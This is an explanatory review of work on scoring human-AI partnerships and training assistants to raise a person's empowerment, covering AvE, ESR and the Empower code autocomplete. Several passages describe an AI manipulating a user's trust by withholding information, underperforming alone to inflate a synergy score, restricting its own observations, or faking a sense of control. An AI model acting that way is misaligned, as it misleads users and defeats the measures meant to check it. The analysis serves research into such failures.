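Some people have already concluded that AI should work without the doctor. In a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies and judged that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at the thinking parts of medicine (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that some of those studies were simulations and pointed to a study in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

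Whyte offered that study as a reason to keep physicians in charge. It also shows that without a physician, the machine still depends on the patient to describe the symptoms and act on the advice. The joint performance of patient and machine is then what matters, and a benchmark that supplies test results on request can't measure it.

### Scoring partnerships in 2026

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call for such measurements to become routine. They argue that researchers build towards whatever benchmarks reward, and that most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, which makes replacement the implicit goal. They would keep those tests as an inexpensive first screen, then test promising systems with simulated users and those close to release with real people.

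They propose starting with real software problems, which people and an AI would each tackle alone and also together, either in live collaboration or by taking turns. This would give H, M and J for the same problems. The researchers would also record how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and test how well people could program without it before and after. The full list of measures also includes what users learn, how much mental effort they spend and whether they feel in control.

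Much of the paper answers objections:

- **Testing with people is slow and expensive.** Laboratories could share platforms and use AI stand-ins for early rounds. The authors concede that today's stand-ins probably show too little of people's biases, fatigue and variety.
- **This belongs to the study of human-computer interaction.** That field's questionnaires and trained observers can't cope with hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries to a leaderboard, so somebody has to find measures that can.
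- **It isn't core AI research.** Good collaboration depends on unsolved technical problems, such as learning from new kinds of human feedback.
- **People vary too much for results to be repeatable.** Careful experimental design can deal with this, and adapting to different users is itself worth testing.
- **Good collaboration is subjective.** Some of it shows in behaviour, such as how often people catch errors, and established questionnaires can measure some of the rest.
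- **No single framework fits every collaboration.** Evaluators can weight the measures differently, so that supervising an AI counts error-catching and pair programming counts fluency.

These replies are reasonable and, like the objections, mostly practical. But the six objections don't include the possibility that the person may have nothing left to add. A benchmark of this kind would detect this, because J would stop exceeding M, though it provides no guidance on what designers should do next.

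Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, go further and make joint performance the objective of training. Current methods mostly reward single answers that people prefer. They would reward the whole course of the work:

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Each reward, r, depends on what the person and the AI did at that step and on everything that happened before. In the paper's example, a programmer at first accepts an AI's suggestions quickly, becomes cautious after some bad ones, and relaxes again as the AI proves reliable. A clarifying question may annoy the programmer now but prevent a week of wrong code. An objective that scores only the next answer would penalise the question, while one that scores the whole project could reward it.

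Chen and colleagues also define complementarity as synergy at a single step, meaning that the reward for the person and machine acting together must exceed the reward for either acting alone. But the objective omits this condition and only adds up the joint rewards, so the total can be highest when the person does nothing. Designers could prevent this by building human oversight into the reward, and they mention oversight as part of a good outcome in programming, but then the reward for oversight is what protects the person's role.

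Chen and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that research should concentrate on AI that works autonomously, and they reply that their approach complements such research. The second is that complementarity is a matter of organising work well. They answer that training matters too, because an AI's behaviour changes what people check and delegate. The third is a safety concern that an AI rewarded for the results of a whole project might learn to manipulate its user's trust, for example by withholding information. They say this strengthens the case for studying such systems, which is true, but it gives little reason to train one.

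### Why the machine ends up with everything

Letting the machine do everything is always one way to divide the work. A system that searches for the division with the highest joint score will therefore include the person only if some cases remain where the person's advantage outweighs the time they take. Similarly, the hallway robot learned to carry its passenger.

This may be the right result for patients. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent, reserving one case in ten for the doctor would mean 19 more wrong diagnoses per thousand patients, which would be hard to defend to the people misdiagnosed.

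Rewarding synergy directly, by training on the gap between joint performance (J) and the machine's performance alone (M), creates a bad incentive, because the machine can also widen the gap by doing worse alone. For example, a machine could solve every problem but leave out the last line for the person to fill in. It would fail alone, succeed with the person, and get a high synergy score.

The broader measures of Kulveit and colleagues could keep people involved because they also count learning and a sense of control. The effect would depend on how each factor is weighted. If accuracy counts for nearly everything, the machine still takes over. The system may learn to produce the feeling of control if that feeling counts for a lot. In either case, the reason to keep the person comes from something other than joint performance, which measures what the pair can bring about and depends on the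 person only while the machine needs help.

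## Empowerment as a measure of control over the future

A joint score measures only the result, so it can be high even when the person does nothing. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens afterwards. If the future would be the same whatever the person did, their empowerment is zero, even if that future is pleasant.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) to help explain how animals survive when one mistake can kill them. (Using it to guide machines that serve people came later, for instance in a 2017 proposal by Salge and Polani.) Klyubin and his colleagues noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they wanted one quantity that covered all three. Counting the available actions wouldn't work, because several actions can have the same result and one action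 can have several possible results. So they used information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to measure how much of a message gets through a communication channel.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, because two such questions settle them, and N equally likely outcomes have log₂ N bits. The general formula also covers outcomes that are not equally likely:

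H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since guessing heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for somebody who knows the action. Suppose a person is equally likely to stay in a room or leave it. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where the person will be. Learning what the person chose removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It would be zero if a robot always dragged the person out, because there would be no uncertainty to remove. It would also be zero if the robot tossed a coin to decide, because knowing the person's choice would not help to predict the coin.

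Mutual information depends on how often the person picks each action. Channel capacity is the highest value it can reach over all possible ways of picking:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

For a telephone line, this is the most information the line can carry, whoever happens to be talking. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as the line, with a person's actions going in at one end and the later state coming out at the other. Empowerment over n steps is the capacity of that line:

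𝔈ₙ = max over p(a₁ … aₙ) of I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ)

The person fixes the sequence of n actions in advance, and Sₙ is the state after they carry it out. The maximum scores the situation, and nobody has to act in a way that achieves it. The formula contains no goals, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power starts from a list of them.

### Four doors

Du and colleagues draw a person in front of four doors that a robot can open. Door A is too small for the person. B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. The table gives the person's empowerment over one step, assuming they can also stay where they are.

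| Situation | Places the person could end up | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All doors closed | 1 | 0 |
| B open | 2 | 1 |
| B and C open | 3 | 1.58 |
| All four open | 3 | 1.58 |
| B open, but the outcome flips 10 per cent of the time | 2 | 0.53 |
| B open, but the outcome flips half the time | 2 | 0 |

When every action works as intended, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places the person can reach. Opening A and D adds no new places, so a robot that maximises empowerment has no reason to open them.

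With all four doors open, the maximum is higher than what the person would get by choosing each action equally often. If they stayed put or took B, C or D equally often, they would end up in the place behind C and D half the time, and their actions would carry 1.5 bits. Choosing each place equally often raises that to the maximum of 1.58 bits.

When the door is faulty, a person who tries to leave sometimes ends up staying, and one who tries to stay sometimes ends up leaving. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, somebody who knows the person's choice still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so empowerment falls from one bit to 0.53. A door that works nine times out of ten therefore gives only about half the control of one that always works. If the outcome were always the opposite of the choice, empowerment would return to a full bit, because a person who knew about the reversal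 could still choose the outcome. The formula gives the same value whether or not the person knows.

Empowerment also doesn't measure how much is at stake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the only choice is whether to press it. The choice of whether to leave a room also counts as one bit.

### Which differences count

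Whether two actions have different results depends on which effects are counted. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The results are the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the feeling of which hand moved also counts. Their measure of empowerment includes only effects the agent itself can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never notice any effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might see it happen.

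The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an experiment with a box in the middle of an open grid. An agent that can push and see the box has the most empowerment near it, because from there the agent can change the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box just as well but cannot see it, its empowerment is the same at every position.

Someone therefore has to choose which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the definition as a "sensor" that picks out the relevant parts of the state. When an assistant computes a person's empowerment, the designer makes the choice, and a careless choice can ruin the measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an agent has maximum empowerment if somebody nearby is writing down everything it does, even if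 it affects nothing else. An assistant could raise a person's score by keeping a log of their movements, if the log counted as part of the state.

### How far ahead to look

The horizon, n in the formula, is the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. Salge and colleagues show its effect in a maze of 100 squares, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room whose walls are a step away has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With five steps there are 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. Empowerment then ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent can reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

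At 100 steps the agent can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Empowerment therefore no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they could interact meaningfully with the world only through weaker stand-ins.

A crate six steps down the hallway therefore makes no difference if the horizon is five, so an assistant robot has no reason to move it. Extending the horizon takes much more computation. Ten steps in the maze already allow nearly ten million action sequences, and the assistants that researchers have trained rely on approximations. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids a sharp cut-off by choosing the future step at random, with nearer steps more likely. If the discount factor is 0.9, the step is on average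 about ten ahead.

Fixing the whole sequence of actions in advance can also understate what people can do. Suppose two doors lead to the same garden, and each morning one of them, at random, is stuck. A person who has to pick a door before looking gets out half the time. If the only thing that counts is whether they reach the garden, their empowerment is 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if they can look first. Versions of empowerment that let later actions depend on what has happened so far are called closed-loop. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version because it never gives a lower value than the fixed-sequence version. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, and most early work ignored it.

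### What people actually do

The maximum credits people with everything they could do, including things they never would. Effective empowerment uses their actual habits instead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as a discounted total:

E[ I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + … ]

Each term is the mutual information between the person's action at that step and a later state, given the person's situation when they act. The main advantage is that an assistant can estimate the total from how people behave around it, without working out how someone more resourceful would behave. The assistant also gets no credit for creating options that nobody uses.

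Effective empowerment, however, gives predictable people low scores. Imagine someone in a burning room who could stay or leave through either of two open doors to different places, but would always take the nearer door. Their empowerment is 1.58 bits, but their effective empowerment is zero, because anybody who knows the situation can already predict both the action and the result, even though that action saves the person's life. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could lock the farther door without lowering the score, and could raise the score by confusing the person so that they sometimes ran the wrong way.

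Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, once a person's goal is given, someone who pursues it in a fixed way generates no information. They conclude that maximising this kind of information is the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it needs randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to remove.

The problem is less severe when the observer doesn't know the goal. If a person is equally likely to want any of four places and always goes straight to the one they want, their actions carry 2 bits of information for the observer. Effective empowerment can therefore work tolerably well for people whose goals vary, or for an assistant that serves many different people. It works poorly for someone with a settled routine, even though they may be happy with that routine.

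The two versions are easy to confuse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if that agent does not choose to leave. That is true of the maximum, but the formula they then use takes the agents' actual behaviour, so an unused key adds nothing.

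### Reachable states and side effects

Empowerment is often just the logarithm of the number of reachable states, but when chance is involved, counting states can't replace the information-theoretic measure. With the faulty door that flips half the time, the person can still end up in either place, so the count is two, the same as for a working door, even though the person can't control which place it will be.

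Researchers have also used reachability to stop a robot from doing damage on the way to some other goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

penalty = average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0 )

R measures how easily the robot could reach state s by acting optimally. It is 1 if the robot is already there, and lower the more steps it would need. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing at its last step. Suppose there are ten possible states, all within reach, and the vase is intact in five of them. If distance doesn't matter, breaking the vase makes those five permanently unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. The robot therefore goes around the vase when the detour loses little reward, but it will still break eggs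 if the reward for an omelette is large enough.

A penalty's effect depends heavily on the baseline it compares the present with. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the moment the robot started work, the robot takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi.

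Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise this penalty. They give the robot a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing) |

Here Qᵢ is the total amount of reward i that the robot could collect from then on. In one small grid world, a penalty based on five random reward functions was enough to stop the robot from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also penalizes a robot for making itself more powerful than its task requires. A designer still has to decide how heavily to weight the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the system runs, in order to limit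 how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

Both penalties resemble empowerment, but they measure what the robot can do rather than what a person can do, and they only restrain a robot that already has some other task. Safety researchers were wary of empowerment when the agent was a machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered minimising an AI system's own empowerment to keep it out of positions where it could do great harm, though it used the million-house button to argue against relying on that measure. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers maximising the agent's empowerment instead, and finds that this would discourage irreversible damage but give the agent a reason to interfere with what others are doing.

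Yang and colleagues identify a further difference, which matters most for people who live alongside machines. A state can remain reachable even when a person's actions no longer determine whether anyone reaches it. Suppose a household robot carries its owner to the bedroom or the sofa each night, following its own rule. The robot could still bring about either outcome, so neither penalty necessarily registers a loss. But the owner ends up in the same place whatever they do, so their empowerment over where they sleep is zero.

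### A machine that obeys every order

Empowerment can favour carrying the person over clearing the hallway. Suppose a building has 64 rooms and, with the hallway clear, the person can reach any of eight of them within the horizon, which gives 3 bits. A robot that carries the person wherever it thinks best gives them 0 bits, because their actions don't affect where they end up. But a robot that carries them to whichever room they name gives them 6 bits, twice as much as clearing the hallway.

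The same calculation applies to a machine that obeys every command. If it understands a thousand orders, and each leads to a different result, a single order gives a person about 10 bits of empowerment. Two successive orders can give nearly 20, while the best position in the maze gave 5.52 bits over five steps. The person could decide with one sentence whether there is a bridge across the river next year. The machine would design the bridge, find the materials and build it, and the person's measured empowerment would be very high although they did none of the work.

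Maximising a person's empowerment therefore works against loss of control, but does not by itself work against substitution. This is an inference from the definition, not a finding from the empowerment literature. The person's score drops sharply if the machine stops following their orders, so a machine that maximises the score has a strong incentive to keep following them. It has no incentive to leave the person any task other than giving orders.

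The grid-world experiments of Du and colleagues could not have shown this, because the simulated person could only walk and the assistant could only move blocks. The person could not ask for or receive a lift, so the assistant could help only by clearing the path.

A perfectly obedient machine also leads to the "tragedy of the Greek gods" problem. If every order works from every situation, the person's empowerment is already at its maximum, and nothing the machine does can raise it. Teaching the person to build bridges, for example, would not increase their empowerment, because they can already get any bridge by asking.

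A designer could leave spoken orders out of the list of actions and count only what people do with their own bodies. Carrying someone on request would then score nothing, and clearing the hallway would score well. But a paralysed person who runs a household by voice would score zero however well the machines obeyed, so training on that measure would not reward an assistant for listening to them. The designer could instead score what the person could do after the machine had gone. That would reward teaching and clearing hallways, but it would give no credit for help that has to continue, such as steering a wheelchair.

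## Assistants trained to increase a person's control

Training an assistant on a person's empowerment requires an estimate of that empowerment at every step. For very small worlds, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives the exact value. It starts with every action equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average. In the earlier four-door example, the person can stay put or go through B, C or D, and C and D lead to the same place. The algorithm starts by giving each action a probability of 1/4. After one round, staying and B each have a probability of 1/3, while C and D each have 1/6. The three places are then equally likely, which gives the maximum of 1.58 bits.

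The algorithm needs the probability of every result of every sequence of actions, which nobody can list for a kitchen or a computer program. Other methods train a network to predict, from the final state, which actions led there. The more accurate its predictions, the more information the final state must contain about the actions, so the network's accuracy sets a lower bound on empowerment. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. Their system, AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), and two later ones, ESR and Empower, rely on rougher estimates, which affected what the assistants learned to do.

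### Clearing blocks from a grid

AvE adds a term to the assistant's usual reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × estimate of the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The weight c sets how much the person's control counts.

In the first test, a simulated person walked towards a goal square on a grid, with blocks too heavy for them to move in the way. The assistant could slide the blocks into free squares and could see the person and the blocks, but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulated 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of different final states of the person and the blocks. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each type of assistant. The table shows how often the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps and, in brackets, the average number of steps in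 successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in the centre, four blocks around them | Person in a corner, two blocks around them |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
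| Raises empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |

The empowering assistant never failed, but a person starting from the centre took two and a half times as many steps with it as with an assistant that knew the goal. The assistant that inferred goals failed when it guessed wrong and slid a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed there until time ran out. Making every square a candidate, which ensured that the true goal was on the list, did not prevent this.

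AvE did better partly because the goal-inference methods it was compared with were weak. A person who walks up to a block and stops gives fairly good evidence of where they want to go, which a better model of people could have used. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant later inferred goals successfully from a far longer list. Du and colleagues themselves suggest a hybrid that infers goals when it can and otherwise switches to raising empowerment, because doing so would move the block off the goal.

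### When spread stands in for control

When positions vary continuously, AvE uses the variance of the end positions, which measures how widely they spread. Counting end states doesn't work in this case because almost every random future ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues tested variance as a stand-in for empowerment on a swinging pendulum whose empowerment was already known. Variance and empowerment were both highest with the pendulum upright, where it can fall either way.

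Spread is still not always an accurate measure of control. Suppose a person moves along a line, and random actions are equally likely to lead to each of the end points below.

| Where the person can end up | Variance | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre left or right, as they choose | 1 | 1 |
| 5 metres left or right, as they choose | 25 | 1 |
| Any whole metre from 5 left to 5 right, as they choose | 10 | 3.46 |
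| 5 metres left or right, at random whatever they do | 25 | 0 |

The variance is higher for two distant places than for eleven places covering the same range, and it doesn't depend on whether the person or chance picks the place. Du and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. Their stand-in assumes that chance disturbs every state about equally and only slightly, so it goes wrong where some states are much more random than others. It was good enough on the grid, where the person still reached the goal in all the trials from the centre and 99 per cent of those from a corner, though with more steps.

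### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The main test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game that most people find very difficult. The player uses one main thruster and two side thrusters to try to land a craft between two flags. A "copilot" received the player's commands and could replace those it rated much worse than the best available action. Its inputs were the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. Its reward still depended on landing between them, so the study tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward rather than a replacement for one.

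Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the empowerment term and one without. The term was the variance of the craft's final position over ten random futures, weighted by 0.001.

The first tests used simulated pilots. One pilot chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time and landed 11.6 per cent of its attempts without a copilot. The ordinary copilot reduced that to 8.5 per cent, and the copilot with the empowerment term raised it to 30.7 per cent. For a pilot that often repeated its previous action, the two copilots did about equally well (38.4 per cent without the term and 37.3 per cent with it). With a pilot that did nothing, the empowering copilot landed 9.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary copilot 5.9 per cent. These landings were substitution, because the pilot contributed nothing to them.

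Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then each played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot. The experimenters balanced the order of the copilots across players and did not tell players how the copilots differed. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with a simulated pilot and kept learning as the person played.

Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowering copilot and 17 per cent with the other, a difference far too large to put down to chance (p < 0.0001). They also answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

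| Statement | With the term | Without it | p, corrected for several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| The copilot's help improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |

Only the first difference remains after the correction. When asked which copilot they preferred, players gave the empowering one an average of 4.9, but their answers varied widely, and the most common was 7.

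An objective meant to increase people's control clearly increased their success, but the evidence that they felt more in control is weaker. Their comments help explain why. The copilot made the craft easier to guide by keeping it slow and steady, but it did this partly by taking away some of their control over the side thrusters. That trade-off may suit a beginner. The study compared the copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show how much better the same people did with either one than they would have done alone.

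With a larger weight on empowerment, the copilot stopped people from landing. A craft in the air can still reach many places, unlike one that has landed, so the empowerment term rewards hovering. The designer therefore has to choose a weight large enough to stabilise the craft but small enough to let it land, which is hard without knowing that the player wants to land.

### Rewarding choice

Franzmeyer (2021) proposed three versions of choice, a measure closely related to empowerment. Discrete choice counts the states another agent could reach within a given number of steps. Entropic choice measures the uncertainty about which state that agent will reach. Immediate choice measures only the uncertainty about the agent's next action, so it takes by far the least computation.

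Unlike empowerment, entropic choice does not subtract uncertainty that comes from chance. A door that opens or jams at random, whatever the person does, gives them 1 bit of entropic choice and no empowerment. Immediate choice, oddly, gives a low score to somebody who knows exactly what they want to do next.

The tests covered grids with doors and dead ends, a food-gathering game and a game of tag, all with simulated agents. The helpers sometimes matched or outperformed agents trained explicitly to cooperate. But with a short horizon, a helper could block another agent from entering a dead end. Entering reduces the number of places that agent can reach over the next few steps, so blocking the way counts as help, even if what the agent wants is at the far end.

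### Comparing two predictions

AvE has to simulate many futures at every step, which becomes impractical as the environment gets larger. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), which learns from recorded play instead. ESR estimates effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does.

Three networks turn their inputs into lists of numbers. The first, φ, takes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. The second, φ′, takes only the current state and the assistant's action. The third, ψ, takes a later state.

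The networks learn through contrastive learning. Training takes a few hundred moments from recorded play and pairs each with a state that came some steps later. Multiplying two lists together gives a score for how well a moment fits a later state. Training raises the scores of true pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. After enough training, the score estimates the logarithm of how many times more likely the later state is after that moment than in general, up to a constant that doesn't affect learning.

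The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores:

reward = [ φ(state, both actions) − φ′(state, assistant's action) ] · ψ(later state)

This is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which knowing the person's action changes the predicted chance of what happened later. Suppose the soup pot had a 25 per cent chance of being full soon, and knowing that the person has picked up an onion raises this to 50 per cent. If the pot does fill, the reward is 1 bit. But if the assistant is going to fill the pot whatever the person does, both predictions are the same and the reward is zero. The average of these rewards over many moments gives the mutual information between the person's actions and the future. The assistant learns to increase its rewards by trial and error, while the networks keep learning from the new play.

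This is closer to a test of relevance than anything in AvE, since the assistant gets no reward for results that would have happened without the person. But it has the same loophole as the obedient machine. If the person could order soup by voice, the order would predict the soup, so the assistant would be rewarded even if it did all the cooking.

On the block-moving grid with two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The harder test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering dishes. A program trained to imitate play took the role of the person.

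| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the useful baseline because it beat AvE in every kitchen and roughly matched or beat reward inference. ESR scored between 21 and 40 per cent higher than the random assistant, which is a real improvement, but its 86-point lead over AvE in the cramped kitchen mostly reflects how badly AvE got in the way.

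One behaviour in Coordination Ring shows the effect of the assistant's training more clearly than the scores do. The assistant waited for the simulated cook to put an onion into an empty pot, then added its own onion to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the cook's action, as the assistant was trained to do, whereas an assistant trained only to finish a dish quickly might well have topped up the fuller pot.

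These cooks and walkers were all simulated, and real people may behave quite differently. ESR also has to observe the person's actions, and it learns by making mistakes while working with them, which would be frustrating for a real person. The method assumes that the assistant and the person see the same things. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could raise its score without helping. The paper also proves a link between this kind of empowerment and the reward a person obtains, under assumptions about what people want. Yang and colleagues point out that research in this line has mostly studied one assistant with one simulated user, or has treated other people as the user's opponents.

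### Completing only what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their system, Empower, is an autocomplete for computer code. It suggests text, which the programmer accepts or rejects before continuing to type. Programmers often complain that an assistant starts well but then writes too much, making a wrong assumption that they have to find and fix. Empower is meant to stop before it makes such an assumption.

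It does so by choosing what the assistant learns to imitate. Training starts from a finished program, cut at a random place. A language model then estimates how likely the text after the cut was, one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word). The assistant learns to produce the longest stretch of tokens that satisfies

−log₂ P(stretch | code so far) < η

The threshold η sets how much unpredictability the assistant may write through. The rule keeps a stretch as long as its probability is above 2 to the power −η, which is 80 per cent for η = 0.32 and about 6 per cent for η = 4. Suppose the tokens after the cut have these probabilities:

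| Token | Its own probability | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 23% |
| 6 | 20% | 5% |

The fourth token settles a decision, perhaps how to store the data. The assistant learns to stop just before that token when η = 0.32, but with η = 4 it continues past it and stops at the next decision. The rule can also stop the assistant where there is no decision, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. If every token were 95 per cent likely, η = 0.32 would end the stretch after four tokens.

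The connection with empowerment runs through entropy. For the programmer's next action and the program that follows,

I(action; future) = H(action) − H(action | future) ≤ H(action)

If the action is easy to predict, H(action) is small, so the programmer's effective empowerment is also small. The programmer loses little control by letting a machine type it and reaches the next real choice sooner.

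This bound is loose in several ways. It is an upper limit on empowerment, so a person can have very little control even when its value is high. The entropy is an average, but the rule estimates it from the single piece of text that came next. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, that method would give 0.15 bits after heads and 3.3 bits after tails, although the entropy is 0.47 bits. The probabilities come from a language model, not from the programmer's own habits. The derivation covers only one action, but the rule applies the result to a whole stretch of text.

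Predictability is also different from importance. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet under the rule the programmer has to choose it. A line that deletes the old copy of a database may be entirely predictable, and under the rule the assistant would write it. Ellis and colleagues filter the examples and then train the assistant to imitate the filtered examples, without computing the programmer's empowerment after a suggestion or using an empowerment reward in training.

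### What programmers accepted

Eighteen people tested Empower with η = 4, each working on one of two short Python problems: moving a player around a grid with lava squares, or simulating a keyboard with odd toggle keys. Each person first spent up to 25 minutes without help. They then had 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the same small Llama model from Meta, but only one had Empower's training. The other had no training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

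| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), as are the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance is not (p = 0.24). Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to the assistant finishing what is obvious and then stopping.

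People may also have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less. It showed each person roughly 9,000 characters of suggestions, against 27,000 from the other assistant, and people rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each. Testing a third assistant that was as brief as Empower but stopped at arbitrary places would show whether brevity alone explains the preference. The deletion figures are ambiguous too. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent of the text they accepted from the other assistant.

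The study's design may have favoured a quiet assistant as well. People had worked on the problem for up to 25 minutes before the assistants appeared, so they probably knew what they wanted to type. The study measured preference, acceptance and deletion, which don't show whether anyone finished sooner.

Simulations did include assistants with short or random suggestion lengths. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems and could accept a suggestion, reject it or finish. The assistants had learned from solutions written by that same model, not by people. The next table compares the percentage of problems solved with Empower (η = 0.32) and with the best alternative.

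| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower scored higher in every comparison, though in one its lead was only 2 points, about the size of the standard error. Brevity alone can't explain this, since assistants limited to ten tokens solved fewer problems even where the programmer accepted their suggestions more often. This is decent evidence that the point at which a suggestion ends affects the results. But Ellis and colleagues give no score for the simulated programmer working alone. The programmer was a much larger model than its assistant, so Empower may have scored higher mainly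 because it harmed the programmer's work less than the other assistants did.

Their combined measure of success is odd for a project about human control. It multiplies each correct solution by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

so the programmer's own writing counts as a cost, at five times the rate of reading. A correct program of 400 tokens scores 0.82 if the programmer writes it all and 0.96 if the assistant does and the programmer only reads it. An assistant trained on this score would have every reason to take over the whole program. Ellis and colleagues used it only to evaluate assistants, and trained on the threshold rule.

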